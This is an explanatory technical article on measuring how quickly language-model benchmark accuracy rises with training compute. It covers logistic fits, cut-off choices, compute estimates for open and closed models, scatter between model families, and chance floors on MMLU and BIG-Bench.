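# Transition widths of language model benchmarks in training compute

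## What a transition width measures

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, for testing it. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. As developers use more computation for training, accuracy tends to stay near the score expected from guessing, then climb, then level off near the maximum. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for computation, this curve looks like a stretched S. The transition width is the horizontal length of the climb, measured in factors of ten.

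### Compute and model families

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then trains it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This stage is part of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining.

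Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments it is trained on. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

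Numbers this far apart are easiest to compare in factors of ten. One order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten in training compute, two OOM are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown by one OOM every 1.2 years since 2017, when the Transformer design behind nearly all current language models appeared.

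A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe and similar data. For example, OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the 175-billion-parameter model. Models in a family differ in little besides compute, so a curve through their scores is easier to interpret than a curve through the scores of models from different developers.

### MMLU and BIG-Bench

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free sources, including practice material for graduate-school and medical licensing exams (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 per subject. In one high-school mathematics question, the task is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ...,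 100, and the options are 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. Every question has four options, so MMLU's chance floor, the score earned by guessing, is 25%.

To score a model, the tester gives it up to five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question and the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

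BIG-Bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is much more mixed, with over 200 tasks that each have their own items and scoring method. Researchers often use a subset of 23 tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the criteria for choosing them, which include that each task used multiple choice or exact-match scoring and that no model had yet beaten the average human rater on it. The tasks include evaluating expressions such as "(not True) or False", closing a sequence of brackets correctly and naming a shape from the code that draws it.

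The chance floor therefore varies by task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing earns 50%, and another five have at most five options. Guessing may earn almost nothing when a model has to write out its answer.

BIG-Bench puts such tasks on one scale with a normalized score, (raw − low) / (high − low). The low end is usually the guessing score, but papers differ on the high end. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes it as an upper bound on the task score. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), a normalized score of 100 represents human expert performance, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below zero. The difference matters for a transition width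 because a normalized score of 90 is 90% of the way up the curve only if the top of the curve is 100.

Both benchmarks are old for the field. Leading models had reached about 88% on MMLU by mid-2024, and Kazemi and colleagues report accuracies above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. These high scores make a width easier to measure, because if every model still scored near the bottom of a benchmark, the data would cover only the start of its curve.

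### The logistic curve

The usual description of the S shape is a logistic curve:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (x − midpoint)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has x = 24. The floor is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The ceiling is the highest score a faultless model could get, which is below 100% if the answer key has mistakes. The midpoint is the training compute at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and it enters the formula as a logarithm, like x. The slope sets how steeply accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in compute.

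*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple picture in which accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with a model's ability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it. Rounding off the two corners gives a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, which is a reason to try the logistic. Better support comes from data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted this same four-parameter curve, also in base-10 logarithms of pretraining compute, to thousands of models on six benchmarks, and it did about as well as a more flexible curve. However, these fits trace the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given compute, so the slopes do not describe a typical model. Other S-shaped curves are possible, and they differ mostly at the two ends.

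The width follows from the formula in a few lines. Let p be the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling:

p = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (x − midpoint)))

Solving for x gives

x = midpoint + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

At p = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, and at p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. The distance between these two points is

transition width = 2 ln 9 / slope = 4.39 / slope

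The same steps with p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 give 2 ln 3 / slope, or 2.20 / slope. This is exactly half the transition width, because ln 9 = 2 ln 3.

A benchmark with a slope of 1.5 per OOM has a transition width of 4.39 / 1.5 = 2.9 OOM, so compute has to grow about 850-fold for a model to go from 10% to 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling. If the midpoint is 10^24 FLOP, the transition runs from about 3.4 × 10^22 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. On MMLU, with the ceiling at 100% for simplicity, accuracy rises from 32.5% to 92.5% over that range.

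The number of percentage points gained per OOM depends on both the slope and the distance between floor and ceiling. At its midpoint, a logistic curve gains slope × (ceiling − floor) / 4 per OOM, which is 28 points for this MMLU example. A benchmark with two options per question and the same slope would gain only 19 points per OOM at its midpoint, because its floor is closer to its ceiling, but its transition width would still be 2.9 OOM.

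The formula above uses the slope against the base-10 logarithm of compute. If a published fit uses the natural logarithm, its slope must be multiplied by 2.30 before the formula applies.

Biochemists have long used the same 10% and 90% marks to measure how a molecule responds to a signal. Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen (2013) note in *Ultrasensitive response motifs* that in the standard curve for a simple enzyme, the input has to rise 81-fold to take the response from 10% to 90%. Since 81 is 9 squared, its natural logarithm is the 2 ln 9 above. An 81-fold rise is 1.9 OOM, so a benchmark with a width of 2.9 OOM responds more gradually to compute than that enzyme does to its input.

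### Why the cut-offs need stating

It is tempting to ask how much compute takes a model "from chance to saturation", but on a logistic curve that distance is infinite. Accuracy gets closer and closer to the floor on one side and to the ceiling on the other without ever touching either. Any finite width depends on a decision about where to start and stop counting, and the decision makes a large difference. For a slope of 1.5 per OOM, and for MMLU with a ceiling of 100%:

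| Cut-offs | Width | At slope 1.5 | Growth in compute | MMLU accuracy at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75% | 2.20 / slope | 1.5 OOM | 29-fold | 43.8% and 81.3% |
| 10–90% | 4.39 / slope | 2.9 OOM | 850-fold | 32.5% and 92.5% |
| 5–95% | 5.89 / slope | 3.9 OOM | 8,400-fold | 28.8% and 96.3% |
| 1–99% | 9.19 / slope | 6.1 OOM | 1.3 million-fold | 25.8% and 99.3% |

Two people could fit the identical curve and report 1.5 OOM and 6.1 OOM, and neither would have made a mistake.

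No row is uniquely correct, but the wide cut-offs have practical problems. The 1% mark on MMLU is only 0.75 points above guessing, and with 14,079 questions the standard error of a score near chance is about 0.4 points. A 1–99 width therefore depends on differences that are barely detectable, and on the assumption that the logistic shape holds far into the tails. The 25–75 width avoids both problems but leaves out half of the rise, and the 10–90 width is a compromise between the two.

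Vision scientists face the same choice when they plot how often a person detects a stimulus against its strength. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) uses the 5% and 95% points of the underlying S-curve, before adjusting it for lucky guesses and lapses of attention. Similarly, "10%" in the transition width means a tenth of the way up from the chance floor, not a raw accuracy of 10%. The paper also gives good reasons for reporting a width instead of a slope. A width is in the same units as the position of the curve, and it keeps its meaning if the logistic is replaced with another S-shaped function, whereas slope parameters from different functions are not comparable.

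### Why the width matters

A narrow width means a modest increase in compute can take a model from useless to reliable at a task. At 0.5 OOM, moving from the 10% mark to the 90% mark takes a little over three times the compute, an increase a developer might make between one model and its successor. At 3 OOM, the same change takes a thousand times the compute, and people will probably have several half-competent models to study along the way.

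Transition widths matter for rules that use compute as a trigger. The EU AI Act, for instance, puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) describe in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. If a dangerous skill has a narrow transition, a model just below that threshold and one modestly above it could differ greatly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls training compute a useful proxy for capability until more direct measures mature. But the proxy has weakened. Pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and developers now get substantial gains from post-training and synthetic data. A width measured in pretraining compute therefore accounts for only part of what makes a current model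 capable.

### Midpoint, width and predictability

People discussing sudden jumps often conflate where a rise happens, how long it takes and whether anyone could have predicted it.

The midpoint locates a transition in training compute but does not determine its width. Two benchmarks can both have a width of 2.9 OOM while one has its midpoint at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 10^25. Knowing where a rise starts is also not enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* recounts 2022 research in which accuracy on a BIG-Bench modular arithmetic task starts to climb after about 10^22 FLOP, but that figure does not show whether the rest of the climb takes half an OOM or three.

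Predictability depends on which models people have already tested, as well as on the curve. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU at four sizes, which they list as 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The scores were 25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%. The largest model was about a quarter of the way from chance (25%) to a ceiling of 100%, and the other three were within one point of chance.

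The logistic formula suggests that it would have been hard to forecast the fourth model's score from the three smaller models. With a slope of 1.5 per OOM, a model 3 OOM below the midpoint should score 25.8% on MMLU, and a model 4 OOM below it should score 25.2%. A tenfold difference in the compute still needed to reach the midpoint therefore changes the score by only 0.6 points, less than twice the standard error. On a single subject with 100 questions, the standard error is more than 4 points, so the difference is too small to detect. Ho and colleagues point out that, in general, forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve.

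A wide transition is easier to forecast because its early part spans more compute, so some model is likely to fall within it. A narrow rise might still be foreseeable if some other measurement on small models tracks it, which is one of the issues in the debate over "emergent" abilities. A fairly wide rise can look like a jump if nobody has tested a model partway up. The GPT-3 results have such a gap, with no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, or about 1.1 OOM in compute.

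## Putting different models on one compute axis

Few model families span enough training compute to show a whole transition. Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, range from 7 to 70 billion parameters and were all trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so they cover one OOM of compute. Measuring a transition 2 or 3 OOM wide requires models from several families. The usual approach is a pooled fit, which is one curve through all the models. This works well if the compute figures are accurate and the families have similar compute efficiency (capability for a given amount of compute), but in practice both conditions fail to some degree.

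### Counting operations

The 6 in "6 × parameters × training tokens" is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this estimate in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* for every model whose parameter and token counts they could find. It gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the smallest Llama 2 model and 8.4 × 10^23 for the largest.

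In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the compute formula should count only those. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, counting all of them overstates its compute eightfold, or by 0.9 orders of magnitude.

Small models with very long training runs are harder to place. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Llama 2 70B. Meta also reports similar MMLU scores for the two, about 67% and 70%, compared with about 46% for Llama 2 7B. On a chart of scores against parameter count, Llama 3 8B would appear far above Llama 2 7B. On a compute axis, it is close to Llama 2 70B, roughly where we would expect it to be from its score.

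However, extra tokens are not a perfect substitute for extra parameters. Ruan and colleagues give a common formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = e + a / parameters^α + b / tokens^β

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Once the parameter term dominates, adding tokens barely lowers the loss, so each amount of compute has a best split between parameters and tokens. Developers often choose to train a smaller model on more tokens than is best for training, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. With the constants that DeepMind published in 2022, Llama 3 8B took about twice the compute that a model with the best split would need for the same loss. With constants from a 2024 refit of DeepMind's data, it took more than five times as much.

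Such a model is therefore 0.3 to 0.7 OOM further right on the axis than its capability warrants. This mostly happens to small models, so it shifts the lower part of a pooled curve to the right and makes the rise look steeper.

Distillation has the opposite effect, because a distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger one and the formula leaves out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI lists distillation and synthetic data among the methods that can use a lot of compute without regulators counting it. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency gains.

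### Closed models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI rarely publish parameter or token counts for their main models, but outsiders can estimate training compute from the number of chips used. 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, perform roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in four months if they run at 40% of full speed. Outsiders often have to guess the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. They can also estimate a model's likely size from the price of using it, which requires a guess about profit margins.

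These guesses can be far from the true values. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. His figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 models is only an upper bound on pretraining, because it includes post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's Sam McCandlish for that clarification.

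A reply in that thread from another user, Vladimir Nesov, shows how an estimate can go wrong. Nesov had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After Kaplan's post, Nesov lowered these guesses to about 450 billion and 60, for which the formula gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. These two moderate changes cut the estimate by a factor of four, or 0.6 OOM, partly because the parameter count enters the formula twice, since the number of tokens is a multiple of it.

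An error that multiplies every model's compute estimate by the same factor shifts the midpoint but doesn't change the width. However, closed models tend to be at the top of the curve, while the models at the bottom are often open ones with published figures, so the error can differ between the two ends. Suppose a benchmark has a true width of 2.9 OOM, and the compute estimates are right at the 10% mark but three times too high at the 90% mark. The measured width will be 3.4 OOM. It is safer to leave closed models out of the fit, or at least to check how much the width changes when their compute estimates shift by half an OOM.

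### Scatter between models widens the curve

Even with perfect compute figures, models with the same compute get different scores. If each model's recipe shifts its curve left or right by some number of OOM, unrelated to the model's size, then at any given compute some models are well into the transition and others have barely started. A pooled fit follows the average of these curves, which rises more slowly than any one of them.

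To calculate how much more slowly, it helps to treat the curve as a probability distribution. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, a logistic curve is the cumulative distribution of a bell-shaped variable with a standard deviation of π / (√3 × slope), or 1.81 / slope. For a slope of 2 per OOM, this is 0.91 OOM. Averaging over shifted curves is equivalent to adding a second, independent random variable, and the variances of independent variables add. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM, the total is

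√(0.91² + 0.80²) = 1.21 OOM

A logistic curve with this standard deviation has a slope of 1.81 / 1.21 = 1.5, so the transition width grows from 2.2 to 2.9 OOM. The averaged curve is not exactly logistic, and if the shifts follow a normal distribution its true 10–90 distance is closer to 3.0, but the approximation is good enough for this purpose. It gives the following widths for other slopes:

| Slope per OOM | True width | Apparent width, scatter of 0.4 OOM | Apparent width, scatter of 0.8 OOM |
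|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 OOM | 1.2 OOM | 2.1 OOM |
| 3 | 1.5 OOM | 1.8 OOM | 2.4 OOM |
| 2 | 2.2 OOM | 2.4 OOM | 2.9 OOM |
| 1 | 4.4 OOM | 4.5 OOM | 4.8 OOM |

Scatter distorts narrow transitions the most. With a scatter of 0.8 OOM, even an instantaneous jump would look about 2 OOM wide, so a pooled fit of this kind could never show that a benchmark has a sharp transition.

A scatter of 0.8 OOM is realistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares how efficiently models turn compute into benchmark performance. Among models from ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile of model-specific efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If the distribution is normal, this gap of 1.6 OOM implies a standard deviation of about 0.63 OOM. Efficiency also varies between developers. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient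 as small developers, and Microsoft is 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure may be inflated because its Phi models learn from synthetic data, and the compute used to produce that data is easy to miss. If developers differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, combining the two sources of variation in quadrature gives a total of 0.8 OOM.

Part of this scatter comes from post-training. In Anthropic data that Radar Digital reports, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better after pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by using only base models, which have had no post-training.

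In principle, someone who knows the scatter can subtract it again:

true width = √(apparent width² − (2.42 × scatter)²)

The estimate of the true width is very sensitive to the scatter. An apparent width of 2.9 OOM implies a true width of 2.2 OOM if the scatter is 0.8 OOM, but only 1.2 OOM if it is 1.1 OOM. Keeping the scatter out of the fit is usually better than correcting for it afterward.

### Progress over time narrows the curve

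The calculation above assumes that efficiency is unrelated to compute. This is false across several years of models, because the largest models tend to be recent and to be trained with better methods. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* has this problem when it relates compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks, so the post could not separate the effect of more compute from that of better training methods.

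Suppose that frontier models gain g OOM of compute each year and a OOM of efficiency. Each year's models then improve as much as they would from g + a OOM of extra compute with an unchanged recipe, but the axis shows only g. The curve shrinks in proportion:

apparent width = true width × g / (g + a)

Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Taking 4.5 gives g = log₁₀(4.5) ≈ 0.65.

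The value of a is much less certain. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues place models on a single capability scale, using their scores on many benchmarks, and measure how steeply capability rises with compute within three of Meta's model families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). They then use the average steepness to work out how much of the progress in frontier models is not explained by growth in compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, so a = 0.78.

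With these values, the apparent width is 46% of the true width, so a transition that takes 2.2 OOM appears to take 1.0.

The range around the sixfold estimate is enormous, from no gain at all to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step. Capability rises more slowly with compute in LLaMA 3.1 than in the two older families, which leaves more progress for efficiency to explain. Ho and colleagues do not know why and trust that family's estimate less. The table applies their figures to a transition with a true width of 2.2 OOM:

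| Efficiency gain per year | Basis in Ho and colleagues | Share of width remaining | Apparent width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | low end of range | 100% | 2.2 OOM |
| 4× | LLaMA 2 | 52% | 1.1 OOM |
| 6× | average of three families | 46% | 1.0 OOM |
| 20× | LLaMA 3.1 | 33% | 0.7 OOM |
| 50× | high end of range | 28% | 0.6 OOM |

The growth rate of compute matters less. If compute grows by one OOM every 1.2 years, the average since 2017, a sixfold efficiency gain still reduces the width from 2.2 to 1.1 OOM.

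This is close to a worst case because it assumes that compute and release date rise together. That is roughly true for a list of each year's largest models, but not for a collection that includes many small recent ones, such as Llama 3 8B.

The two biases can also offset each other. If each OOM of compute comes with a third of an OOM of efficiency, and the remaining scatter is 0.8 OOM, the scatter widens a 2.2 OOM transition to 2.9 OOM and the efficiency trend narrows it back to 2.2. This cancellation is not reliable. A pooled fit to flagship models from many years will probably make the width too narrow, and a fit to models of all sizes from one year will probably make it too wide.

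Ho and colleagues also assume that a better recipe helps equally at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test. Many innovations may help large models more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. That is an extra 0.56 OOM of efficiency over five OOM of compute, enough to reduce a width of 2.2 OOM to 2.0. This narrowing would be real rather than a bias, because a family with that design would go through the transition over fewer OOM of compute.

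### Fitting families separately or with their own shifts

The simplest remedy is to fit each model family separately, but Ruan and colleagues note that open families usually have only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions.

Such a fit can leave the width very uncertain, as it does for Llama 2. The family's 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models score about 46%, 54% and 70% on MMLU. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the smallest and largest models imply a slope of 1.35 per OOM and a width of 3.3 OOM. The two smaller models imply a width of 2.4 OOM, and the two larger models imply 3.7 OOM. All three estimates extrapolate well beyond the single OOM that the family covers.

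A compromise is to fit several families together, with one slope for all of them and a separate midpoint for each. Five families of four models give 20 data points for six unknowns, if the floor and ceiling are already known. The separate midpoints account for constant differences in efficiency between families, including those due to release date, so both biases largely disappear. The method still depends on the assumption that the families share a slope.

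Ruan and colleagues drop that assumption too. Their method starts from the correlation between scores on different benchmarks. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. They then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The first combination, which is close to a general average, explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%.

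Within each family, the first combination rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). The line has a different height and steepness for each family. Writing S for this capability score and x for the base-10 logarithm of compute, and using only one combination for simplicity, the model is

S = steepness of family × x + shift of family

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c × S + d

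Here p is the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling, as before, and c and d are the same for every family. Substituting the first line into the second gives a logistic curve in compute with a slope of c × steepness, so

transition width = 4.39 / (c × steepness of family)

A benchmark therefore has one width in units of capability but may have a different width in compute for each model family. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rises 1.7 times as steeply with compute in LLaMA 2 as in LLaMA 3.1, so the same benchmark's transition would span 1.7 times as many OOM in LLaMA 3.1. The width in compute may have to be reported as a range across recipes.

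The second line needs no compute figures, so models such as GPT-4 can help locate the curve even though their compute is secret. But the fit is partly circular if the benchmark being studied is one of those that make up S, so it is better to leave that benchmark out when calculating S. S is also a weighted sum of scores that cannot go above 100%, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line once models approach the top of most of the tests.

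### Preparing every model for the test

Some of the apparent efficiency of newer models may come from training on large amounts of exam-style questions and answers, which older models may have had little of. This is different from contamination, in which the training data includes the test items themselves.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a 2024 paper by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, proposes giving every model the same additional task-relevant training before testing. Newer models had clearly beaten older ones with similar compute on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but that advantage largely disappeared after the extra training.

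If this holds for other benchmarks, part of the apparent progress in training methods is practice, and the method would reduce both the scatter between families and the trend over time. Real differences in efficiency, such as those due to better general data, would remain. The method requires access to the models' weights, which excludes most closed models. It also changes the curve from describing models' performance as released to describing their performance after equal preparation, and it can move the point at which a rise begins.

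### Fitting the upper edge

Another option is to trace the best scores at each level of compute instead of typical ones. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly evaluated ones from 2022 to 2026, most of them with post-training. They fit a 0.98-quantile sigmoid, which only the top 2% of models should exceed, by penalizing a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

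They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a curve through the maximum would have to follow outliers, whatever the reason for their scores. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

Fitting a quantile also avoids the bias from averaging scores across models, which widens the transition. If efficiency only shifts each model's curve left or right, the model at the 98th percentile of efficiency is also at the 98th percentile of accuracy. As long as the scatter is the same at every compute, the upper edge therefore has exactly the same shape as the typical curve but lies further left, by about 1.6 OOM for a scatter of 0.8 OOM. A fit to median scores would also remove this bias.

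Real scatter is less regular. The leaderboard that supplied most of the existing models includes over 600 built on Llama 3 8B and far fewer built on 70-billion-parameter models. If developers try more post-training recipes on some sizes than on others, the upper edge can slope differently from the typical curve.

To test whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. The coverage error is the difference between that share and 98%. The table shows the result, along with the accuracy that the fitted curves give at 10^24 FLOP:

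| Benchmark | Content | Upper edge at 10^24 FLOP | Coverage error within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 82.8% | no |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder successor to MMLU | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark | 53.9% | no |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps about long stories | 53.5% | yes |
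| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | yes |

The stability on four of the six tasks is encouraging but weak evidence about widths. A flat line, which ignores compute, has an average coverage error of 3.6% on new models, compared with 2.2% for the sigmoid. Since the flat line does this well, a curve with a badly wrong slope could also pass the test. The fitting penalty is more sensitive to the shape of the curve, and on new models it is about 21% lower for the sigmoid than for the flat line.

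The choice of method also depends on how base models compare with the upper edge. Base models score close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, so post-training changes the curve little. They score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so a width for base models on those benchmarks describes something quite different from a width for the upper edge.

MATH Level 5 is also where the curve moved most. In a separate analysis by parameter count and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the upper edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 over the period, compared with 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. Extra compute explains part of the rise, because newer models of the same size usually train on more tokens. But going from 2 to 15 trillion tokens adds only 0.9 OOM. For that alone to take MATH Level 5 accuracy from 3% to 94%, the curve would need a slope of about 7 per OOM,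 or a width of 0.6 OOM. Better recipes more likely explain most of the rise.

The shape of the curve also seems to have changed. Among newly evaluated models, the upper edge of MATH Level 5 scores rose mainly at high compute and little at low compute. The estimated effect of model size on this benchmark also tripled between the start and end of the data. Scale-dependent improvements would produce this pattern, and shifting the curve separately for each period would not correct for it. A width for MATH Level 5 is therefore meaningful only for models from about the same time.

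Fitting each period separately requires many models, but testing all of them may be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that selects models for the information they add about the curve and spreads its choices across the range of compute. It recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing workload, with larger models weighted more heavily, and with as little as 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

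## Fixing the floor and the ceiling

A width also depends on the floor and the ceiling. Rescaling converts each score to a fraction of the distance between them, (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, a score of 62.5% rescales to 50% if the ceiling is 100%, but to 58% if the ceiling is 90%. Epoch AI applies this formula in its capabilities index, which combines 59 benchmarks. It sets the score from guessing to 0 and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the maximum possible score to 1.

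### What happens without rescaling

Suppose a four-option test has a true width of 3 OOM, and someone fits a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100% instead of from 25% to 100%. The true slope is 4.39 / 3 = 1.46 per OOM. At the midpoint, the score is 62.5% and rises by 1.46 × 0.75 / 4 = 0.275 per OOM.

A 0-to-1 logistic with slope s rises by s × score × (1 − score), which is 0.234 × s at the same score. To match the true curve there, s must be 1.17, so the reported width is 4.39 / 1.17 = 3.75 OOM. This is 25% too wide, and the percentage error is the same whatever the true width is.

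A ceiling of 90% makes the error larger. The midpoint is then at 57.5%, where the true curve rises by 1.46 × 0.65 / 4 = 0.238 per OOM and the 0-to-1 logistic rises by 0.244 × s. Setting these equal gives a slope of 0.97 and a width of 4.5 OOM, 50% more than the true value. Using the correct floor but leaving the ceiling at 100% would give a width of 3.4 OOM.

These figures match the curves only at the midpoint. In practice, a wrong floor causes the most error when many of the models are weak, and a wrong ceiling when many are strong. For example, with the ceiling at 100%, a 0-to-1 logistic through the true curve's 10% mark and midpoint has a width of 5.3 OOM, while one through the midpoint and the 90% mark has a width of 3.3 OOM.

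### Why the floor can differ from random guessing

A small language model may not score at the obvious floor, one divided by the number of options, because it doesn't guess at random. On many benchmarks, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest length-adjusted probability. Even a model with no information about the subject may give higher probabilities to options with common words, which can raise or lower its score.

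Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the floor directly. They trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOP, and averaged their scores:

| Benchmark | Content | Random guessing | Measured floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | 25% | 29.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 25% | 21.5% |
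| SciQ | science exam questions | 25% | 30.4% |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 25% | 25.2% |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 50% | 53% |

The floor on ARC-Challenge is below 25%, probably because its creators kept only questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong, so shallow associations lead models to wrong options. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) also allow a single item's floor to be below chance if a wrong option systematically attracts models.

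With a floor of 25%, a tiny model that scores 29.1% on ARC-Easy would seem to be 5% of the way up the curve. On PIQA, with a floor of 50%, it would seem to be 6% of the way up. If most models are near the midpoint, either mistake makes a 3 OOM transition look only about 0.2 OOM wider. These mistakes matter more for claims about where a rise begins.

The tiny models used to measure a floor may have learned something. If their scores rise with compute, their average partly reflects the start of the curve rather than the floor, so it is worth checking that the scores are flat before using the average.

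The floor varies by task on BIG-Bench Hard, so rescaling each task before averaging changes its weight in the average. One raw percentage point becomes two rescaled points on a two-option task, but remains one point on a task where random guessing scores zero.

### Sampling error near the floor

Even with the right floor, the start of a rise is hard to see. If each item is an independent draw, the standard error of a score is

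standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

The table applies this formula to tests of 14,000 items, about the size of MMLU, and 250 items, the size of most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A single model has to score roughly two standard errors above the floor before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the last two columns show where that happens on a curve with a width of 3 OOM and a ceiling of 100%:

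| Test | Standard error at the floor | Detectable at this share of the rise | Distance below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 items, four options | 0.37 points | 1.0% | 3.2 OOM |
| 14,000 items, two options | 0.42 points | 1.7% | 2.8 OOM |
| 250 items, four options | 2.7 points | 7.3% | 1.7 OOM |
| 250 items, two options | 3.2 points | 12.6% | 1.3 OOM |

The same underlying curve would seem to start rising 1.4 OOM later on the small four-option test than on the large one, a 26-fold difference in compute. On the small two-option test, the rise becomes detectable only after the 10% mark, 1.5 OOM below the midpoint. Someone who plotted those scores would see a flat line followed by a climb, and might call it a sudden jump.

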